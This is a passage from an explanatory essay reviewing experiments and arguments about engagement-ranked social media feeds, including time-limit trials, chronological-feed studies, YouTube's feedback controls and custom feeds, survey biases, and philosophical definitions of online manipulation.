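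The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar of the hourly rate. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which at that rate is the effect of a charge of $1.09 an hour. If the limits removed all temptation, temptation had been raising use by as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour would.

The researchers estimate the strength of habit from how the effect of the payment faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. Their estimates imply that a lasting cut of one minute a day eventually weakens the habit enough to remove about another 0.49 minutes. That second cut weakens the habit a little more, and so on. The long-run effect of removing temptation is therefore

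$$24.3 \times (1 + 0.49 + 0.49^2 + \dots) = \frac{24.3}{1-0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

which is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from the measured effect of the limits and the rest from the model of habit. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow over the weeks as the habit fades. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have weakened. I would trust the measured 16% more than the 31% if there weren't also reasons to think both are too low.

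People snoozed their limits, so the limits can't have removed all temptation. Most of the other methods the researchers tried gave higher estimates, as did weighting the sample to look more like the American population. The effect also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

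The experiment doesn't show whether ranking caused any of this use, because no participant had a version of Facebook or YouTube that ranked posts differently. The six apps also include web browsers, and people open Snapchat to write to friends. According to the 2026 brief, short video has grown enormously since 2020, which may have changed how much of people's use is unwanted.

### Whether cutting down made people better off

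The payment raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which chance could explain. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both groups' phone use also moved closer to the amount they called ideal.

People with the limits became more likely to think their phones made their lives better, but people paid to cut down did not, although they cut their use far more. Freely chosen cuts may do more good per minute cut than paid ones. Overall improvements in the survey answers were also two to three times larger among people who, before the experiment, had most wanted to cut down or had scored high on a phone addiction scale.

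Giving up a platform completely has had effects of a similar size. According to the 2026 brief, leaving Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 SD in an earlier experiment, and five extra weeks away from Facebook or Instagram raised a related measure by about 0.05 SD in a later one. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), deactivating Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election raised participants' well-being but reduced their knowledge of politics.

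Watching less is not a gain in itself, because someone can watch more than they would like and still be much better off with YouTube than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. That loss comes to about $20 billion a year across all American users. The researchers also cite estimates that a single platform provides Americans with between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value a year.

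### Using a product one would rather did not exist

Estimates of a platform's value are usually based on how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this can be badly misleading because a popular platform may harm people who don't use it. In their 2023 working paper, they give social exclusion as an example.

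Suppose a student would want $40 to leave TikTok for a month while her friends stayed, but would pay $15 for her and her friends all to be without it. (The figures are invented.) By the usual method, TikTok is worth $40 to her. But the $40 measures only how much worse off she would be leaving alone than staying. Compared with a world without TikTok, she is $15 worse off using it and would be $55 worse off as the only one to leave.

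Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had money at stake in their answers. Both platforms made the students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. They also found that a large share of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

Unlike someone who watches on impulse, the student may never lose control. While her friends use TikTok, opening it is the right decision for her, and she would decide the same after a night's thought. A time limit on her alone would leave her worse off, whereas someone who overstays can benefit from a limit even if nobody else has one. Her problem goes away only if many people leave together. Her viewing records would look much like those of someone who loves the app, and a survey asking whether each video was worth her time might not reveal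 the problem either.

The two problems can reinforce each other, since one person's lapse of self-control, such as scrolling late at night, may give their friends more reason to be online. But the trap may be weaker for most adults than for college students, who see each other every day and may have more to lose by missing what everyone is talking about. It is probably also weaker on YouTube, where people mostly watch strangers, than on a network of friends.

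### Taking the ranking away

Limits and payments change how much people use a feed, so researchers have to change the order of the posts to find out what the ranking itself does. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the results of an experiment during the 2020 American election. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds for three months, while others kept the usual ranking.

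People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the drop in time alone can't show whether the chronological feed served them better or worse.

With a chronological feed, people saw more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The switch also removed Facebook's demotions of clickbait, so the trial didn't test what would happen if Facebook kept those demotions but stopped ranking posts for engagement.

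Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result from another trial during the same election, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of their attitudes.

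These results count against the idea that a few months of a different feed will change people's politics. They are much weaker evidence about what people want from a feed, because a feed can make someone's evenings better or worse without changing how they feel about the other party.

A more recent trial on X did find a political effect. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 American users and found that the ranking directly affected political hostility. This need not conflict with the Facebook findings, because the trials changed different things on different platforms. The method may matter more than the result, because it relied on a technical workaround that did not require X's cooperation. Other researchers could use it to reorder a feed by what users say they want, which Milli and colleagues could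 only simulate. After a month, they could ask the users whether they wanted to keep the new feed.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried something close to this with news articles, though only one article at a time. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train two models, one for each kind of preference.

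In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles. The software then recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen to fit the person's actual preferences, their ideal preferences, or neither. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, they had to read and rate the recommended article, so the ratings did not come only from people who had wanted to read it.

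Both models beat the random choice on every measure. The researchers then compared them for the 2,504 people for whom the two would have picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale:

| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
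| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The model fitted to actual preferences would win an A/B test that counted clicks, but the model fitted to ideal preferences did better on most of the other measures. This is the clearest experimental case of a recommender getting fewer clicks while people say it served them better.

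The exception is that people enjoyed the actual model's recommendations more. That model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the ideal model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance. It isn't obvious that enjoyment should count for less than feeling improved. Asking people what they would "ideally" read may also bring out what they think they ought to read, which someone comfortable with their taste for gossip might not endorse. People said they would pay slightly more for the ideal model's recommendations, which is some evidence against this, although they never had to pay.

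An experiment with one article in one sitting also cannot show whether people would come back. In Anwar's model, a feed of worthy items loses its viewers to more tempting items elsewhere, and the drop from 52% to 40% suggests that this could happen here. The experiment's two models both learned from what people said rather than from real clicks, so it compares two kinds of stated preference. A feed trained on behaviour might do better or worse than the "actual" one.

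### Short trials, volunteers and everyone else's feed

Even a three-month experiment, which is long for an experiment, can end before people's habits have finished changing. A three-month trial of chronological feeds could miss a late reversal like the one in Facebook's long clickbait experiment. The benefits of a time limit could similarly grow as old habits fade or disappear as people tire of it, and the slight decline that Allcott and colleagues saw over 12 weeks isn't enough to tell which would happen.

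Relying on volunteers also limits what these experiments can show. Facebook and Instagram showed Allcott and colleagues' advertisements to about 3.3 million people, of whom 26,101 clicked. After several stages of screening and consent, fewer than 2,000 remained. Researchers can correct for age, sex and income, but not for whatever makes someone willing to install an app that records their screen. All of these participants were also adults. The main effects were similar for those under 30, but that is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond.

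The trials also changed only the participants' feeds, so, as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiment by Guess and colleagues does not measure how ranking affects what people post. If everybody switched to a chronological feed, people who post would have less reason to provoke replies but more reason to post constantly, so the result could be better or worse than the trial suggests.

If people use social media partly because their friends do, time limits for everyone would probably reduce each person's use by more than limits for only a few people.

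### Feeds that people describe in words

Platforms have begun to let viewers write down what they want. YouTube's Home page can treat one woodworking video as a sign that the viewer has a lasting new interest, according to Keverenge (2026) in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*. In 2025, YouTube started testing a tool that let some people correct this by typing a request. It announced the full version, Custom Feeds, on 23 September 2026. One of its examples was "evening wind down with long documentaries", according to Yildirim (2026) in *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*.

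The rollout began in the United States on 22 October, in English only. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that viewers can keep three custom feeds, or eight with YouTube Premium. The feeds appear at the top of Home, and viewers can return to the ordinary recommendations at any time. People who have turned off their watch history, some of them to avoid being profiled, cannot use custom feeds.

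Yildirim describes similar tools from other companies that let people adjust their recommendations on Instagram, Threads, TikTok and Spotify, and writes that the platforms are betting these tools will increase engagement. That could happen without any conflict between the platforms' interests and their users', if people use the platforms more because they like what they get.

A written request can help with temptation, because the viewer makes it before the thumbnails appear. It helps less with watching for too long, since a person can ask for "guided meditations under 10 minutes" and still watch twelve of them. It also does nothing directly about a thumbnail that misrepresents a documentary. Yildirim found that the software suggested requests, including "cozy pop girl feed", so some requests will reflect what YouTube predicted people would accept.

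There is little evidence yet on whether people use these tools. YouTube has not published how many viewers write requests or return to the feeds they create. Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, though the experiment with time limits suggests that many more might if someone showed them how. On YouTube, viewers have to press a button to open Custom Feeds, Home remains the default, and a request is deleted after 30 days without use.

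YouTube told users of the earlier test version that it was closely monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue. Those figures don't show which viewing choices people are happier with afterward. If someone asks for long documentaries at lunchtime and opens the ordinary Home page at eleven that night, they have made one choice in advance and another in the moment. YouTube records both choices and could ask that person the next morning which one they were happier with.

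## Why the effect is hard for viewers and platforms to notice

People who plan to watch one thing and then watch another may never notice the conflict. The platform may not notice either, even if it has a record of both choices. Several mechanisms could explain this, but only some are supported by long experiments, and the others are only plausible.

### What viewers notice and what they miss

The simplest explanation is that a click feels like one's own choice, so whatever follows it seems to be what one wanted. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, asked 120 American users to name three things about YouTube's mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time, and three that made them feel least in control. All of them had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the past week. These were the features they mentioned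 most:

| Feature | Mentions | Share saying "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People clearly notice autoplay, which acts before they have decided anything. They also notice irrelevant recommendations. In all 42 answers about these, people said the recommendations reduced their control, compared with only 53% of the 45 answers about relevant ones. Relevant suggestions are therefore less likely to feel like interference, which is indirect evidence that the influence of a feed that suits the viewer is hard to notice. But the same difference would appear if many of the relevant recommendations helped people find what they wanted.

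Some participants credited themselves instead of the app. They mentioned willpower in 28 answers about feeling in control and in only one about losing control. Lukoff and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves when things go well and blame the app when they don't. If so, viewers overlook the app's influence mainly when they are satisfied.

Viewers can also be slow to notice the effect. One participant described clicking on appealing thumbnails and then wondering how they had got there and why they were watching. A few complained of clickbait, but more often people liked the videos and felt there were too many, or that they came at the wrong time. In follow-up sessions with 13 users, people preferred more control when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking a recipe, and were content to let the app take over when they wanted to relax.

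Research on regret suggests that many people notice a conflict. Lukoff and colleagues cite work in which people said that their desire to consume media often clashed with their plans, and that they failed to resist it about three-quarters of the time. But people can report only the regret they feel, so these answers can't show how much unwanted viewing they don't regret. Comparing people's estimates of their viewing time with the app's records would reveal some of it. Someone who guesses 40 minutes when the app recorded 90 hasn't noticed how long they watched, whether or not they regret it. In 26 of the 28 survey answers about watch history and statistics, people said that seeing these records gave them more control, which hints that people lose track of their viewing.

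Another proposed reason is that viewers never see the main thing they give up by watching, such as a better video or an earlier night. This explanation rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In a TikTok experiment by Masood and colleagues, people's experience got worse when the researchers secretly removed videos, so viewers can sense a loss without knowing what is missing. But those viewers could compare the altered feed with their usual one. Someone whose feed has been equally mediocre for years has no better feed to compare it with.

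Personalisation makes comparison even harder. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* simulated a TikTok user who searched for sports betting and then watched every betting video in the feed. Betting videos made up 44.5% of that user's next 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for a new account that skipped everything. A real viewer sees only one of these feeds. To find out what a single action does, the researchers had to copy an account's viewing history into several others and make the copies behave differently. In a trial of the method, four copies received about as many cookery videos as the original, so any later difference would come from what each account did. Viewers would therefore struggle to work out what is shaping their feed, though the paper doesn't test whether they do.

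Small changes are also easy to miss. YouTube's engineers reported gains of 0.24% and 0.45% from changes to its ranking model. A 0.5% increase adds 18 seconds to an hour of viewing, which nobody would notice. A hundred such increases would turn the hour into 99 minutes if every gain lasted and compounded. The published tests are good evidence that single steps are small, but it is an inference that viewers don't notice the total.

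The weakest explanation is that viewers forget the wait when a video finally delivers. This resembles the peak-end rule in psychology, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. If the safe in the restoration video had held gold, viewers might have forgotten the eighteen dull minutes before the door opened and given the video five stars. A platform could test this by asking some randomly chosen viewers halfway through whether the video was worth their time, and asking the others at the end.

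Noticing a feed's pull may not weaken it. Lerman argues that people who fully understand that their feed is built for engagement are still influenced by it. She offers no new data, but Wasike's results fit her argument. A lesson on clickbait made people better at recognising it but barely changed how willing they said they were to click.

### Testing the feed by pressing its buttons

Viewers who dislike their recommendations can tell the platform and see whether the recommendations change. *Quantitative study*, by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether this works on YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and that randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a message that viewers can already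 send themselves: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from their watch history. In a placebo group, the button did nothing, and a sixth group had no button.

Only 6,147 people rejected a video, and they rejected an average of about five. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, on whether the two were too similar. A model trained on their judgements classified the rest of the 163 million pairs. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of later recommendations in the placebo group were too similar to the rejected video.

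Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls with 140 simulated users. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. Apart from those in comparison groups, the accounts then made up to 40 attempts to get rid of the topic by one method. The researchers also surveyed American YouTube users, 274 of whom passed their attention checks. The table sets these results beside the figures for real users from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*:

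| Control | Unwanted videos prevented (real users) | Fall in topic's share of Home page (simulated users) | People who knew of it | Rating by people who had used it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |

The results for "not interested" differed sharply between simulated users and real people. The simulated users pressed it repeatedly about one topic and watched nothing more on that topic, while real people pressed it a few times and carried on with their usual viewing. The simulated results also come from a small sample of five accounts per method for each topic, with ten recommendations from each account's Home page. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, and Mozilla also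 found the controls less effective there.

Mozilla used a strict standard, counting any later video that was too similar as a failure, even if the person had pressed the button only once. One of its examples pairs two Fox News clips by the same presenter, one about the Canadian prime minister and the other about transgender people, and someone annoyed by one might not have minded the other. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers, The Independent reported. That is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure, but it also means that a viewer who wants to stop seeing a topic is using a tool YouTube did not design for that.

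People who had used the controls gave the highest ratings to the two that worked best in Mozilla's test, so they may have some sense of what works. But the effect is hard to judge from experience. If "not interested" prevented 11% of all unwanted recommendations, the number would fall from 23 in every 1,000 to about 20, which no one could detect by eye. Similar videos also became rarer over the weeks, probably because the supply of popular videos changed or because YouTube lets old interests fade. Someone with the placebo button could therefore easily have concluded that it worked. Asking the placebo group whether their recommendations had improved would directly test what viewers can notice.

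TikTok's "Not interested" button worked well in the more recent experiment with simulated users. In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that watched them and then pressed the button. The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history. Viewers may never find the button, because TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

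The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic they had rejected. In 11 of 15 runs, TikTok soon showed significantly more of the topic to those that had only skipped it than to accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* calls this a relapse, which it would be for someone trying to give up betting. But someone who went back to watching every cookery video, as these accounts did with their topics, might want the topic back, and the two people would behave the same way on TikTok.

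Real users are also less persistent than simulated ones. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) said that after finishing a single long video, she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to counteract its strong effect.

### Why a platform's own figures can mislead it

Platforms have far more data than any viewer and can compare one feed with another, but they still depend on viewers to tell them what their behaviour meant. Few viewers answer surveys, which is a bigger problem when those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 viewers are satisfied, and that 3% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey but only 1% of the others do. The platform receives 18 good reports and 4 bad ones, and concludes that 82% of its viewers are satisfied when the true figure is 60%. Surveying a million people with the same response rates would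 produce the same error, and the larger sample would make the result look more reliable.

A platform can correct survey results for differences it has recorded, such as age or viewing habits, as Meta does with its Reels survey. It can't correct in this way if annoyed people answer less often than contented people of the same age and habits. Low response rates are well documented, but there is little evidence that viewers who don't answer are less satisfied. They could equally be more satisfied, if people answer mainly when they have a complaint.

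Viewers may also stay silent because giving feedback is inconvenient. People who had Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference became statistically significant only when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, which weakens the result because it excluded people based on the behaviour being measured. Still, the relative gap was about the same with or without them, and the extra button did not detectably reduce viewing.

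Some dissatisfied viewers leave without saying anything. Twelve of the people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer suited them or became repetitive. Some meant this as a message, including one who wanted to let the system "cool down". But a platform can't easily distinguish people who stay away in protest from those who are just on holiday.

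Short tests can miss slow dissatisfaction. In Facebook's long clickbait experiment, activity eventually fell, but not within the first month. Keeping a small group on the old feed for years would help reveal such losses. But even in a longer test, session length can't distinguish a valuable feed from a moreish one, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues identified.

Finally, a model trained on past behaviour tends to confirm its own predictions. Suppose a feed shows someone 90 gossip videos and 10 science videos, and the person clicks on nine of the gossip videos and one of the science ones. A model that counted clicks would infer a strong taste for gossip, although the person clicked on a tenth of each. Comparing click rates would avoid this mistake, but one click on ten videos is weak evidence about the person's interest in science, and the feed may stop showing science videos before the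 model has more data.

Lerman cites an experiment called MusicLab as evidence of such loops. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Early success made songs more visible, which made them more successful, and the same song could succeed in one group and fail in another that had started under identical conditions. People's opinions of a song when they couldn't see the ranking were a poor guide to its success. This is direct evidence about a list that everyone shares, whereas a personalised feed learns about each viewer, which could correct some of these accidents or create a separate loop for each person.

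The loop has limits on YouTube. After the simulated users had watched 40 videos on one topic, that topic's average share of the Home page rose from 2–11%, depending on the topic, to 20–37%. It never exceeded half. For left-wing politics, YouTube extrapolated well beyond the account's history, drawing nearly all of its recommendations on the topic from channels the account had not watched. But it kept recommending other subjects, which is why Liu and colleagues avoid the term "filter bubble".

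Lerman calls the problem "functional misalignment": the software predicts behaviour, as its designers intended, but this differs systematically from serving what people value. She argues that collecting more data on behaviour will therefore not help, and that predicting it more accurately may make matters worse. Her argument applies to platforms that predict only behaviour. YouTube's engineers also trained their 2019 ranking model to predict satisfaction, and it raised both satisfaction and engagement. The argument is weaker against platforms that also use surveys, although these rely on the few people who answer.

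### Is it manipulation?

A feed that influences viewers without their noticing can naturally be described as manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) explains that on this view the target must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily, so an attempt that the target notices does not count. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which work openly.

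One thumbnail shows a famous footballer next to a safe, but he never appears in the video. People who click to see him don't know that the picture is false and can't easily find out without watching, so the influence is hidden. Someone who sees through the trick and clicks for fun is not being manipulated, on this view.

Even an accurate thumbnail may involve hidden influence. If a thumbnail shows two celebrities shouting at each other, and they do so in the video, viewers know what they will get and can weigh it against going to bed. But they may not know that YouTube chose this picture for them, and a calmer one for somebody else, because people like them watched for longer. This counts as hidden influence if viewers need to know how the thumbnail was chosen, but not if they only need a rough understanding of what creators are trying to do, as they have with ordinary advertising.

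Klenk thinks that manipulation need not be hidden. He describes a woman who works in online marketing and starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies use it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that the advertisements either coerced her by leaving her no real choice or gave her bad reasons that she was free to reject. Neither description seems quite right, because she can ignore the advertisements and they offer her no argument.

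His other objection, which does not depend on how one feels about such cases, is that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on whether the customer catches him. The same sales talk would no longer be manipulation if the customer made a lucky guess about what he was doing. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests that people who fail to notice it are partly to blame. One could answer that manipulation requires only an attempt at hidden influence, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject this.

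Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do something and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later renamed this the indifference view because "careless" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. The definition does not imply that manipulation is always wrong. Parents, for example, often influence small children this way.

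On this account, the creator who added the footballer acted manipulatively even towards viewers who laughed at the picture, because he did not care whether it gave them a reason to watch. Whether the celebrity thumbnail is manipulative depends on why its creator chose it. It is manipulative if she generated twenty pictures and would have used whichever held people longest, accurate or not, but not if she wanted to show people what was in the video. The same picture can therefore be manipulative on one channel and innocent on another, and viewers cannot tell which. On this account, much ordinary testing is also manipulative, which is easier to accept if calling something manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong.

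A ranking model, rather than either creator, determines who sees the thumbnail, and perhaps nobody at YouTube has ever looked at the picture. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* concentrates on influence that is not accidental, which can include the influence of recommender systems. If the model promotes the picture of the footballer because similar pictures earned watch time, the promotion is not accidental, even though no one intended this particular deception. But Klenk's definition refers to an aim, so anyone who doubts that software has aims must look for one among people. If an image generator added the footballer and the creator didn't notice, the only people left to consider are those at YouTube who decided what the ranking should reward.

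Whether YouTube was indifferent to its viewers depends partly on what its staff knew at the time. Before they looked at individual sessions in 2011, they may have believed that views reflected what people wanted. Once they had seen a boxing fan click on four wrong videos in a row, leaving the ranking unchanged would have shown indifference. The celebrity thumbnail is a harder case. Suppose the ranking keeps showing such videos to a man who regrets watching them every time. If he has said so in surveys and the company disregards his answers, Klenk's description of manipulation fits the company well. If he has never said anything, the company may be harming him without manipulating him.

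If YouTube labeled a thumbnail as the winner of a watch-time test, the influence would be less hidden, and Susser and colleagues might no longer call the celebrity thumbnail manipulative. For Klenk, the label would make no difference, because the creator would still have chosen the picture for the same reason. He also warns that tying manipulation to hiddenness encourages governments to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining the people responsible.
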